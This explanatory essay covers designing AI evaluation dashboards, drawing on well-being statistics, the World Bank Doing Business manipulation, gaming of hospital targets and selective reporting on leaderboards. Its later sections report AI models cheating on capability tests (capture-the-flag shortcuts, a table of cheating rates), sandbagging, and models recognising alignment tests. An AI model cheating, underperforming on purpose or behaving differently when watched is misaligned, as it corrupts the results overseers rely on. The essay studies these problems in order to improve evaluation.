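The wheel printed its values as numbers. A radar chart, another round chart popular for comparing AI models, draws a model's scores as a shape. Each test has an axis running out from the centre, the score is a point on that axis, and lines join neighbouring points. Readers tend to judge the model by the size of the shape.

With $n$ evenly spaced axes and scores $s_1$ to $s_n$, the area is

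$$\text{area} = \frac{1}{2}\sin\left(\frac{2\pi}{n}\right)\left(s_1s_2 + s_2s_3 + \dots + s_ns_1\right)$$

The formula multiplies each score by its neighbour, so the order of the axes affects the result. Take a model that scores 1 on two capability tests and 0.2 on two safety tests. With four axes the sine is 1, and the area is half the sum of the products:

| Order around the chart | Sum of products | Area |
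|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0.2, 0.2 | 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.2 = 1.44 | 0.72 |
| 1, 0.2, 1, 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.80 | 0.40 |

Grouping the tests by domain, as most designers would by default, makes the shape on the radar chart 80% larger than alternating the domains does. If the two low scores were 0, the shape's area would be 0.5 when grouped and 0 when alternated.

The area of a radar chart depends on the order of its axes, and it exaggerates differences between models. A model that gets 0.6 on every test scores 20% higher than one that gets 0.5, but its shape is 44% larger. Bars or dots on a common scale avoid both problems, because readers compare lengths or positions, which don't change when the rows are reordered. For a release decision, a table with one row per test is better still, because it has room for each result's error margin and date.

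### Seven measures each quarter and the rest once a year

The ONS had set a limit of about 60 measures to keep quarterly updates manageable, but this turned out to be too high. Heys (2026), in *How the ONS is streamlining its approach to national well-being*, explains that the sources publish at different times and that the quarterly updates put a lot of pressure on staff. The updates were also very hard to interpret. If only 30 of the 60 measures had new data and all 30 pointed the same way, nobody could tell whether the other 30 would later agree.

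From 2026 the ONS updates its full set of well-being measures once a year and publishes seven headline measures every quarter. It made the change partly to save resources. In a separate announcement, the ONS listed the change among steps towards cutting its statistical outputs by 10% in 2026, so that it could repair its core economic statistics after critical reviews.

These are the seven areas, with the figures the ONS published in September 2026:

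| Area | Headline measure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Personal well-being | People with low life satisfaction | 5.0% (January to March) |
| Social capital | People who trust most others | 65.3% (June) |
| Health | People who report good or very good health | 70.5% (April to June) |
| Education and opportunity | People aged 16 to 24 not in education, employment or training | 13.0% (April to June) |
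| Material well-being | GDP per head | Up 1.0% on a year earlier (April to June) |
| Governance | People who tend to trust the UK government | 25.1% (June) |
| Environment | Greenhouse gas emissions per head, since replaced by the low-carbon share of energy use | 21.2% (January to March) |

The ONS looked for measures that were updated quarterly, covered the whole UK or at least Great Britain, were high quality with few revisions, were broadly comparable internationally, and were easy for the public to understand. It presents the seven measures as early signals for their areas, which they do not fully cover.

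In the month that it launched the headline set, the ONS paused the quarterly estimates of greenhouse gas emissions used for the environmental measure, although annual figures continue. By September it had replaced them with the share of energy that comes from low-carbon sources. This is a weaker measure because the share can rise while the country burns more fossil fuel. If energy use grows from 100 units to 110 and the low-carbon share rises from 20% to 21%, energy from all other sources still grows from 80 units to about 87.

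Short histories also limit what a dashboard can show. In its first headline bulletin, the ONS could include only three of the seven measures in its chart of long-term change. Three others did not have long enough series, and a break in the series for young people ruled out a reliable comparison. A long history was not one of the selection criteria, but it probably should be for any measure used mainly to show a trend.

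Frequent updates are useful because they show changes that an annual dashboard can miss. Trust in the UK government was 21.9% at the turn of the year, 29.2% in March and 25.1% in June. The annual dashboard includes only the March figure, the highest of the three.

An AI developer could use the same two speeds, rerunning a few headline tests whenever it updates a model and the full set for each new model. But it should not copy the requirement for frequent data too strictly, because that would exclude slow tests, such as trials of how much a model helps people with dangerous biology. The headline set would then favor automated benchmarks and mostly show what is easy to measure. It is better to include the results of slow tests and print their dates beside them.

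### What should accompany each figure

Figures published on the same day can describe different periods. In the dashboard's first annual update, in June 2026, the ONS reported inflation for April 2026, household recycling for 2023, and household wealth for April 2020 to March 2022.

The problem is greater internationally, where several of the indicators on the UN dashboard lag by two to four years. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP wants every indicator to appear at least once a year. Countries can start with whatever they have, as long as they meet a minimum reporting standard. For each indicator they should publish:

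- the figure and its trend over time;
- its definition, source, reference period and geographical coverage, and the institution that produced it;
- information on how timely it is;
- results for separate groups where these exist and are relevant, and a statement of which breakdowns are not yet feasible;
- known limitations, breaks in the series and changes of method.

These details can change how a reader understands a result. In its September 2026 bulletin, the ONS reported that GDP per head had increased in both the short and the long term. For most of the headline measures, "long term" means five years, but for GDP per head it meant one year, over which the increase was 1.0%. In the June bulletin, long-term growth in the same measure was 11.6%, because that comparison went back to early 2021, during the pandemic. Both bulletins give the dates, but a reader who sees only a column of upward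 arrows can't tell that the comparison periods differ.

The UN standard leaves out the margin of error, which AI evaluators need. A country might mention it under "known limitations", but it should have its own entry next to the result.

### Tests that wear out

A life expectancy figure from two years ago is still roughly right. AI results go out of date much faster, and so do the tests. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, whereas countries take decades to approach the top of a life expectancy scale, such as 85 years.

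Epoch AI's data for three mathematics benchmarks show how quickly one test has to replace another. GSM8K contains school problems, OTIS Mock AIME contains practice problems for a competition, and FrontierMath contains much harder problems.

| Model | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 92% | 1% | – |
| GPT-4o mini (July 2024) | 91% | 7% | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | – | 58% | 3% |
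| GPT-5 (August 2025) | – | 91% | 27% |

The second benchmark went from almost impossible to almost solved in 29 months. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam are rising in a similar way. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the best model scored 13.4% when the exam came out in early 2025, and a later leader, Gemini 3.1, scored 44.7%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, although that model could use tools.

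A safety test whose scores are near the maximum can still detect a model that suddenly does much worse. An evaluator should therefore take it off the dashboard's front page but keep running it, perhaps in the short form that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried.

### Replacing a test without breaking the series

The simplest way to replace a test is to stop the old series and start a new one. The ONS did this when it changed its measure of inflation, and it published a table listing the removed indicator and its replacement. But after such a change, readers have no comparable scores to show whether models have improved since last year. If the best model scored 94% on the old test and the next one scores 30% on a harder test, the percentages alone do not show which model is better.

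To connect the two series, an evaluator has to run both tests on some of the same models. The Epoch Capabilities Index works this way. Its equation can be rearranged to give a model's capability $C$ from its score $p$ on a test with difficulty $D$ and slope $\alpha$:

$$C = D + \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose the old test has a difficulty of 100 and both tests have a slope of 0.1. A model scores 80% on the old test, so its capability is about 113.9. If the same model scores 20% on the new test, the new test's difficulty must be about 127.7. A later model that scores 50% on the new test therefore has a capability of about 127.7. The evaluator doesn't need to give it the old test, where its expected score is about 94%.

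The results can depend heavily on the score of the model that connects the tests. If that model scored 2% instead of 1% on the new test, the test's estimated difficulty would fall by 7 points, and so would the estimated capability of every later model measured only on that test. A change from 50% to 51% would lower the estimate by only 0.4 points. In Epoch AI's data for the three mathematics benchmarks, five models have scores on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME, but they connect the two tests poorly because all five score between 82% and 92% on the first and between 1% and 7% on the second. The index as a whole is less fragile because it draws on dozens of benchmarks, but that doesn't protect someone replacing a single test.

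Evaluators should introduce a replacement test while the best models still get only about half of the old one right, and run both on several models before retiring the old one. They should also write down in advance what score will trigger a replacement, so that a developer can't declare a test obsolete right after its model does badly on it.

This method works only if the new test is a harder version of the old one. Tests of resistance to attack often don't meet this condition, because a new kind of attack may exploit a different weakness, and an older model might withstand it better than a newer one. In that case it is more honest to start a new line on the chart.

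### METR's longer tasks

METR's 50% time horizon partly avoids this problem because it is measured in hours of human work instead of points on a particular test. A score of 30% on a new set of tasks means little to someone who knows only the old set, but a 12-hour horizon is defined the same way on both.

The tasks still have to be long enough. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. In a simplified version of METR's calculation, a model with horizon $h$ completes a task of length $t$ with probability $p$, where

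$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

and $\beta$ describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that a model completes 80% of eight-hour tasks, so that the left side is 4. If $\beta$ is 2, its horizon is 16 hours. If $\beta$ is 1, it is 32 hours. Only longer tasks can settle which is right. This is one reason why METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was so wide.

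In early 2026 METR moved to a revised set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, which added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones. Using the revised estimates, *METR time horizons now 10x year* calculates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. METR's estimate of the pace of progress also rose noticeably with the update. Past estimates can change even when the unit stays the same, so a chart should use estimates from one version of the test throughout. Joining old estimates for early models to new estimates for later ones could make a change of tasks look like a change in AI.

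As Fox notes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, the extra tasks stayed useful only briefly, and longer tasks were increasingly expensive to build and check. By November, Kinniment and colleagues at METR were reporting horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks whose answers could be checked. Anyone who plots that figure after the 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 should also run the older model on the new tasks, or at least mark where the tasks changed.

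In METR's November figures, horizons double every 3.6 months, which is again about tenfold a year. At that rate, a test set meant to last three years would need tasks a thousand times as long as today's 27-hour horizon. That is 27,000 hours, or more than 13 years of full-time work for one person. Nobody can time people on such tasks, so METR and others will have to keep replacing their tests or find something other than length to measure.

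The unit has other limits besides the uneven steps that Fithian found. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents do much worse when evaluators judge the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. It also says METR doesn't publish the length of task that a model completes 99% of the time because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Yet a company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised would probably care more about 99% than about 50%.

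### A reporting sheet for each test

Dashboard designers can adapt the UN standard into a short sheet for each test on an AI dashboard. The right-hand column shows example entries for METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6.

| UN requirement | What an AI evaluator should enter | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Figure and trend | Result, margin of error, and earlier models' results on the same version of the test | About 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66), with earlier models re-estimated on the same tasks |
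| Definition | What the test measures, how it is scored, and whether high is good | Length of task completed half the time; higher means more capable, which is not always safer |
| Source and producer | Who built the test, who ran it and who paid | METR built and ran it; funding to be stated |
| Reference period | Date of the run, exact model version, effort setting, tools, and whether safeguards were on | Early 2026; settings to be stated |
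| Geographical coverage | Languages, kinds of task and kinds of user | Mostly software tasks |
| Timeliness | Time from test to publication, and date of the next run | Newer models and harder tasks available since November 2026 |
| Breakdown by group | Results by category, and which breakdowns are missing | 50% and 80% success; no 99% |
| Limitations and breaks | Known faults, changes of version, and the score at which the test will be replaced | Too few very long tasks; version 1.1 added longer ones |

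The reference period row needs the most care. An AI result describes a particular version of a model rather than a particular year, as a well-being figure does. Anthropic tests several snapshots during training, so a result in a system card might come from an earlier snapshot than the one customers get. If a developer changes the model or its safeguards after release, it should mark the old results as out of date until it has rerun the tests.

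For a hundred tests, developers could keep the hundred sheets in a public database rather than add them to a system card of more than 200 pages. A test's definition, source and coverage rarely change between models, so developers could update only the results, dates and settings. The card would then need just one row per test, with a link to its sheet. A test that the developer planned but did not run should keep its row, with the reason in place of a result.

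## Protecting the indicators from gaming

A reporting sheet for every test doesn't help much if the people filling it in want a particular result. Statisticians have worried about this problem for half a century, and two versions of it have names.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In the 1970s several governments tried to control inflation through the money supply, because the two had tended to move together. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, warned in 1975 that such a regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". If a central bank limits one type of deposit, for instance, banks can invent another that serves the same purpose. The better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about audits of British universities (McIntyre,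 2000).

The American psychologist Donald Campbell had an idea similar to Goodhart's at about the same time, and arguably earlier, according to *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). Campbell argued that the more people rely on a number for social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

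*Goodhart's and Campbell's Law are different* (alexwlchan) points out that the two laws describe different kinds of harm. If a school drops music to raise its mathematics results, Goodhart's law explains why parents can now learn less about the school from those results, while Campbell's law explains why the children are worse off. An AI developer can do similar damage by training a model so heavily to pass a refusal test that it stops answering nurses' questions about overdoses.

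The four main ways to raise an indicator without improving what it stands for are to falsify the data, improve only the part that is measured, report results selectively, and change the method. The remedies differ. For example, an audit can catch a hospital that falsifies its waiting times, but it won't reveal that a target was badly chosen if the hospital meets it honestly.

### How China stayed in 78th place

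The World Bank's annual *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy it was to run a firm there. By 2019 it covered 190 countries and 41 indicators. About 60 staff and consultants compiled it from roughly 490,000 data points, according to the World Bank's internal audit, *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020).

China ranked 78th in the 2017 edition, and its officials repeatedly told the Bank's leaders that this did not reflect their reforms. The Bank was then negotiating with its member countries, including China, for more capital. In October 2017, the draft of the next edition ranked China 85th. Its score had risen, but countries ranked near it had improved more.

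*Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) reconstructs what happened next from 80,000 documents and more than three dozen interviews. The law firm WilmerHale conducted the inquiry for the World Bank's board. The Doing Business team had already cleared the report for printing when aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, called a meeting about how China could rank higher. The aides asked for a calculation that added Hong Kong's data to China's, which would have lifted China to 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled this out for political reasons. She asked what would happen if the team used only the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's results instead of a weighted average of the two, but that would have raised other countries' ranks as well.

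A small group of managers then looked for data points that were open to reasonable question and that they could change with the "least damage" to the rest of the report. They altered three, on starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes. China's score rose by nearly one point, and the country returned to 78th place.

The officials first tried to change the method, and altered the data only when that failed. The alterations were hard to spot. For example, experts disagreed about the effect of a Chinese law on secured loans, and the managers replaced a cautious reading of the law with a generous one. A reviewer who looked at that figure alone might well have approved it.

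Data was altered again two years later. According to the inquiry, a senior manager, Simeon Djankov, had the team raise Saudi Arabia's score so that it would overtake Jordan as the most improved country. He also stopped three of Azerbaijan's reforms from counting, and brought forward a change of method after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score. Bloomberg's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data* reports that with the right data, Saudi Arabia would not have come first and Azerbaijan would have been among the top ten improvers.

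The Bank's auditors interviewed 15 members of the team. Nine said they had come under direct or indirect pressure to manipulate data, and eight said they had done so. The team's main control was a review of each figure by three colleagues, but five of the nine irregularities that staff eventually reported had gone through it. Such a review is little use when the reviewers' own boss gives the instruction to manipulate the data. Over three editions, the team made 112 changes after the draft had circulated within the Bank. Only the nine irregularities lacked a properly documented reason, so a much cruder check, for late changes without one, would have caught them all.

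Staff reported the problem in June 2020, after Djankov had left. The Bank paused the report, published corrections that December, and ended it on 16 September 2021, the day it released the inquiry's findings. The World Bank (2021) said, "Trust in the research of the World Bank Group is vital." Georgieva, who by then ran the International Monetary Fund, rejected the findings about her role, according to Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities*. The inquiry found no proof that Kim had directly ordered improper changes.

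### B-READY and the rankings that came back

The successor, Business Ready (B-READY), began in 2024 with 50 economies. The World Bank's *Business Ready 2025* (2025) covers 101, and the Bank plans to publish results for 164 by the end of 2026. The report scores each economy from 0 to 100 on ten topics, such as taxation and labour, and on three pillars: the rules, the public services that support them, and how efficiently both work in practice. In the 2025 edition, Czechia leads on rules, South Korea on public services and Singapore on efficiency. The Bank groups economies into fifths but does not publish an overall score.

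The other changes answer the inquiry more directly. The World Bank's *Business Ready (B-READY) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2023) explains that governments may fill in the questionnaires, but the team uses their answers only to check those of private experts, which take precedence. The project's rules are now in a written manual, and the Bank publishes its detailed data with tools for recalculating the results. Outsiders can't reproduce everything in the 2025 edition, because the Bank restricts access to some of the data.

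Norman Loayza, who directs the World Bank's indicators group, told the magazine Site Selection that B-READY avoids rankings because they encourage unhealthy competition, such as a race to deregulate. The magazine then averaged the three pillars and printed a top ten, with Singapore first, in *New World Bank 'Business Ready' Rankings Offer a More Transparent Version*. After the 2025 edition, a Philippine official welcomed the country's 53rd place out of 101, according to The Manila Times' *Philippines ranks 53rd in World Bank's 2025 business readiness report* (2026). The Bank itself plots the average of the three pillars in one chart, to show that firms are more productive in better business environments.

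An agency therefore can't prevent a ranking by declining to publish one, but there is some benefit in having no official rank for governments to lobby over. Asia Times mentions the criticism that, in practice, the changes offer only a more fragmented ranking system. The public data and written rules probably protect B-READY more than the lack of an overall score does, because people outside the Bank can now scrutinize any late change to a country's figures.

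### Targets for English hospitals

The Doing Business case is mostly about the people who produced the figures. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, 2006) examines what happens when the organisations being measured have strong reasons to look good. From 2001, the government rated each English hospital trust from zero to three stars, based largely on whether it met waiting-time targets. Twelve trusts got no stars in the first year, and six of their chief executives lost their jobs.

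Reported performance improved. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by 2004. Some ambulance services had been reaching as few as 40% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. Once the target counted towards their star ratings, even the worst service reported nearly 70%.

Part of the reported improvement was real, but Bevan and Hood found several kinds of gaming. About a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to under eight minutes. Services also classed anywhere from fewer than 10% to more than 50% of emergency calls as life-threatening, so the target did not apply to the same kinds of calls everywhere. Some patients waited in ambulances outside the hospital because the four-hour clock started only when they went in. Some hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the period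 when the government measured their emergency departments. In a later independent survey, 77% of patients reported spending less than four hours in the department, compared with 96% in the official figures.

The worst case was at Bristol Eye Hospital, which met its target for new patients without falsifying data. It cancelled and delayed follow-up appointments, which had no target, and at least 25 patients lost some of their sight over two years as a result.

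Bevan and Hood wanted to keep targets, but thought the government had acted as if the measured part of performance could stand for the whole, and had done too little to check the figures. They proposed independent inspection and less predictable measurement, so that managers could not know exactly what to game. AI evaluators who keep their test questions secret take the same approach.

The economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer made a related argument about well-being in *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?* (2007). People have had little reason to lie about their happiness in surveys, because nothing depended on their answers. If a government made average happiness its official goal, ministers would have a reason to manipulate the measure, and citizens would have a reason to report misery to get more help. Frey and Stutzer would therefore use happiness research to inform public debate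 rather than to set a target for governments to maximise.

This argument is more convincing about ministers than about citizens. One person's answer hardly moves a national average, so a person gains almost nothing by lying strategically, whereas a minister who can change the survey controls the whole figure. The argument has also barely been tested, because governments have attached few consequences to their well-being dashboards. AI test results already have large consequences. Eriksson and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act relies on benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks, and cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI.

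### How statistical agencies protect their figures

Official statisticians rely on a handful of protections, most of which Doing Business lacked.

Legal independence means that the people who produce the figures don't have to obey those who want the figures to look good. In Britain, a 2007 law put the Office for National Statistics under a statistics authority that answers to Parliament rather than a minister. The World Bank's Doing Business team, by contrast, worked under executives who were negotiating with China.

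Argentina shows what can happen without this protection. In 2007 its government replaced the official in charge of the consumer price index, and official inflation soon fell far below the price increases shoppers saw. *Online and Official Price Indexes* (Cavallo, 2013) compares official inflation with inflation calculated from supermarket website prices in five Latin American countries. In Argentina the online rate was nearly three times the official rate, while in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela the two were much closer.

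Release dates fixed in advance stop a government from holding back bad unemployment figures until after an election. Limits on early access stop officials from pressing for changes before publication. UK rules allow ministers to see many official statistics up to 24 hours early, but the ONS ended this privilege for its own figures in 2017. At the World Bank, Kim's office had China's new rank on 11 October, almost three weeks before the report came out. Machen and colleagues recommended that nobody outside the team see rankings until the report is final.

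Published methods give junior staff written rules they can cite. Several people told the inquiry that the late change affecting Azerbaijan broke the Bank's policy, but nobody could produce a written rule. Djankov defended the decision to ignore Azerbaijan's reforms by citing an "Uzbekistan Protocol", but this was also unwritten, and other team members said they did not know it as an established principle.

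The last protection is to keep the organization that produces an indicator separate from the body it judges. The World Bank sold advice to governments, including advice on improving their business rules, and then graded the results. Saudi Arabia was a major customer. Machen and colleagues warned that this could look as if countries were paying for a better rank, and that the Bank had an interest in showing that its advice worked.

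These protections work well against a producer that falsifies data, hides results or changes the method, but much less well against a hospital that improves only what is measured. Protecting the eye patients in Bristol would have required an additional target for follow-up appointments, or an inspector who asked what the hospital had stopped doing.

### Whether a longer list is harder to game

Having many indicators did not protect Doing Business from gaming, although people who favour dashboards often argue that many indicators are harder to game than one. The World Bank added the 41 indicators up into one score, so the managers only had to find the easiest ones to change. They raised a country seven places by altering three data points.

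A small example shows how much the rule for combining scores matters. Suppose that an index averages ten indicators, and that a point on the first costs one day of gaming, a point on the second costs two days, and so on up to ten. To raise the average by one point, a developer needs ten extra points in total and can get them all from the first indicator:

$$\text{cost of raising the average} = 10 \times 1 = 10 \text{ days}$$

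$$\text{cost of raising every indicator} = 1 + 2 + \dots + 10 = 55 \text{ days}$$

If the evaluator adds an eleventh indicator that takes only half a day to raise by one point, the average becomes easier to game, because raising it by one point now takes $11 \times 0.5 = 5.5$ days. Raising every indicator by one point takes slightly longer than before, 55.5 days. Adding indicators therefore makes gaming harder only if each one has to be good enough by itself.

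Near-duplicate tests weaken even that protection. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether models refuse harmful requests, rank models almost identically, so a developer who trains a model to refuse more will probably raise both scores. On a dashboard with ten such tests, the developer needs to game only one behavior to raise all ten scores.

A long list also gives developers more results to choose from. Suppose two equally good models each have an even chance of leading on any one of 20 independent tests. The first model has a 99.4% chance of leading on at least five, so its developer can almost always publish a table of five tests that shows it ahead on all of them.

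Developers do choose, to some extent, which test results to report. Zhu and colleagues found scores for only 56 of their 117 models even on Humanity's Last Exam, the top test in their index, and for 61 on AIME 2025. Some gaps are innocent, since there is no reason to give an expert exam to a small model built for translation. But readers usually can't tell whether a score is missing because the test was irrelevant or because the model did badly.

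A long list of indicators is harder to game than a short one if someone other than the developer sets the list in advance, the developer has to publish every result, and a good result cannot offset a bad one. Without those conditions, a long list may well be easier to game.

### Twenty-seven private entries

The clearest evidence on selective reporting in AI comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study by Shivalika Singh, Sara Hooker and colleagues of Chatbot Arena, which rates models using people's votes between them. The site let some companies test unreleased models privately and publish only the results they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to releasing Llama 4.

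This can raise a rating even if all the versions are equally good, because each rating includes some luck and the highest of many ratings is usually a lucky one. If ratings have a standard error of 10 points and a company enters 27 identical models, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average, which is most of the gap between the top four companies in March 2026. Singh and colleagues tested this by entering two identical copies of one of their own models, which got ratings of 1,052 and 1,069.

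Access to the votes and prompts was also unequal. "The Leaderboard Illusion" estimates that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Chatbot Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. In the paper's experiment, raising the share of this data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. That test uses prompts from the same site, so the gain doesn't show that the model had become more useful elsewhere.

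The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis and said any developer could submit more models for testing. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard. But the Llama 4 case is hard to dismiss. Meta announced a high rating for an experimental version tuned for conversation, which ranked second. The version that people could download ranked 32nd when the site later tested it.

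Test questions can also get into training data by accident, because benchmark questions and their answers often appear on the web and developers train models on web text. A model that has memorised the answers looks like one that can solve the problems. Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI checked for this in 2024 by writing more than a thousand new school mathematics problems in the style of GSM8K. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, though the leading models showed little or no drop. Evaluators can therefore measure contamination, which varies from one developer to another, by testing models on a fresh set of similar questions.

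Keeping test questions private helps prevent gaming as long as the people who hold them are independent of the developers being tested. Epoch AI built the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath with funding from OpenAI, and acknowledged in January 2025 that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI withheld some problems from OpenAI to test its models, but other developers had reason to want a clearer separation between OpenAI and the benchmark.

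### Models that cheat

People did the gaming in all these cases, but AI models can also do it themselves, without their developer wanting them to. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. In the institute's cyber tests, a model has to break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of text called a flag. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models in the study, from OpenAI and Anthropic, sometimes took shortcuts or did things the rules explicitly banned.

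In a capture-the-flag test, a model can get the flag by exploiting a mistake in the test instead of breaking into the system, and the results look the same either way. Counting the shortcut as a success overstates the ability the test was meant to measure. But the shortcut may itself be worrying, because a model that ignores the rules of a test may also ignore its user's instructions.

In early December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes results from the company's own safety tests. Across 25 scenarios, it gives these cheating rates for five of the models:

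| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The spread in cheating rates is too wide to be noise, and the rate differed greatly even between the two Google models. The exact percentages should not be applied to other tests, because 25 scenarios are a small sample and a model may cheat more when honest work is difficult. Evaluators should read what the agent did, count a pass obtained by cheating as a failure, and print the cheating rate next to the score, because otherwise a benchmark result means very little for a model that cheats in half of its runs.

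Gaming can also produce scores that are too low. Eriksson and colleagues cite research showing that developers can make a model underperform on chosen tests, which researchers call *sandbagging*. A developer in a hurry to release a model would have a reason to want a low score on a test of dangerous knowledge, because a low score there is reassuring.

### Models that notice the test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Alignment evaluations place a model in an invented situation, often one where it could deceive or exceed its permissions, and record what it does.

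Well-being statistics have no real equivalent to a model that changes its behavior when it detects a test. A person may give an interviewer a flattering answer, but a country's life expectancy doesn't rise because statisticians are counting deaths. The closest parallel is the English hospitals that brought in extra staff for the measurement period. They needed to know the dates in advance, though, while a model can look for clues in each task that it is being tested.

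A model could suspect a test every time and still act exactly as it would with a real user. However, there is some evidence that the suspicion affects behavior. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with it in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests.

Suppose a model gives no harmful response in 300 tests. Normally this would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1%. But if the model recognised 96% of the tests and, in the worst case, always behaved well when it did, only the other 12 tests would provide any information about its behaviour with real users. Zero failures in 12 tests are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 22%. Running more tests of the same kind would help very little, because the model would recognise most of those too.

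The statistical agencies' protections cannot stop a model from behaving differently when it recognises a test. An independent evaluator with published methods and a fixed release date would get the same misleading result, and publishing the test scenarios could make them easier to recognise. Evaluators have to make tests more realistic, for example by building them from real tasks, and compare the results with how the model behaves after release. They should also report how often the model seemed to suspect a test, and give separate results for the runs in which it did not. These reports may still miss cases in which the model suspected a test without putting it into words.

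### Which protections AI evaluation has

| Protection in official statistics | State in AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Legal independence | Public institutes such as AISI test some models, but usually need the developer's cooperation before release |
| Release dates fixed in advance | Largely missing; the developer decides when the system card appears |
| Limits on early access | Largely missing for results, which the developer sees first; private questions protect some tests |
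| Published methods | Partial; many benchmarks and risk thresholds are public, but much in-house test software is not |
| Producer separate from the body being judged | Weak; developers run most of the tests behind their own releases |

AI evaluators have some advantages over statistical agencies. They can record everything a model writes and does during a test, which is how AISI found the cheating. No comparable record exists of how Chinese entrepreneurs registered firms in 2017. Outsiders can also repeat a public benchmark once a model is on sale, much as Cavallo collected Argentine prices independently. By then, though, the company has already decided to release the model and may have changed it since its own tests.

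Developers see their own results before anyone else does, and this gap is the hardest to close because they need those results to fix their models. The easiest remedy is to limit what they can do with the results. Before the final round of testing, a developer could register with an outside body the tests it will run, the settings, and the number of versions it will try. It would then publish every registered result and give a written reason for any later change. An outside auditor with little time could start with the changes that lack a written reason. At the World Bank, that would have meant starting with nine of 112 changes.

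## Moving from the dashboard to a release decision

A developer could register its tests in advance, publish every result and then release the model regardless of the results. Publishing accurate figures doesn't oblige anyone to act on them, as well-being statisticians have found. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP concedes that earlier dashboards had little effect on mainstream policy, and warns that "statistical capacity without political commitment and leadership produces unused data".

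### What well-being dashboards changed

The group gives several reasons for the limited uptake. GDP is a single number that everyone knows, and laws and financial rules already refer to it. The alternatives are fragmented, and politicians have little to gain from adopting any of them. The rules probably matter most. No rule requires a response when a country's loneliness figure gets worse, whereas decisions about cheap loans to poorer countries, for example, still centre on GDP. A finance minister therefore has to care about GDP even if it is a poor measure of progress.

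The group believes that well-being indicators last when governments build them into budgets and routine administration. Italy did this with a law in 2016. Its finance ministry reports to parliament on twelve indicators, chosen from the national statistics office's much longer list, and forecasts how some of them will change under the government's plans. The twelve include healthy life expectancy, income inequality, the length of civil court cases, and the amount of illegal building.

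New Zealand's government presented its first Wellbeing Budget in 2019. Ministries had to show how their spending bids would serve five priorities, and the budget included a NZ$1.9 billion mental health package. A 2020 law required governments to state well-being objectives in the budget, and the Treasury to report on well-being at least every four years. The coalition that took office in late 2023 dropped the Wellbeing Budget name, and in 2025 it proposed removing these requirements from the law. The Netherlands has a more modest arrangement that has lasted better. Since 2018 its statistics office has published a well-being monitor each May, when parliament reviews the government's spending for the previous year.

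These arrangements require a government to explain itself, but they don't require any specific response if an indicator deteriorates. It is also hard to show that they changed any particular decision. New Zealand might well have spent the money on mental health without a dashboard, because a government inquiry had already called for major changes to mental health services in 2018.

The UK tied well-being more directly to individual decisions. Under Treasury guidance from 2021, officials can value a one-point rise in one person's life satisfaction, on a 0-to-10 scale, at £13,000 a year in 2019 prices. If a befriending scheme raised the life satisfaction of 10,000 lonely people by 0.2 points for a year, officials could count that as a £26 million benefit and compare it with the scheme's cost.

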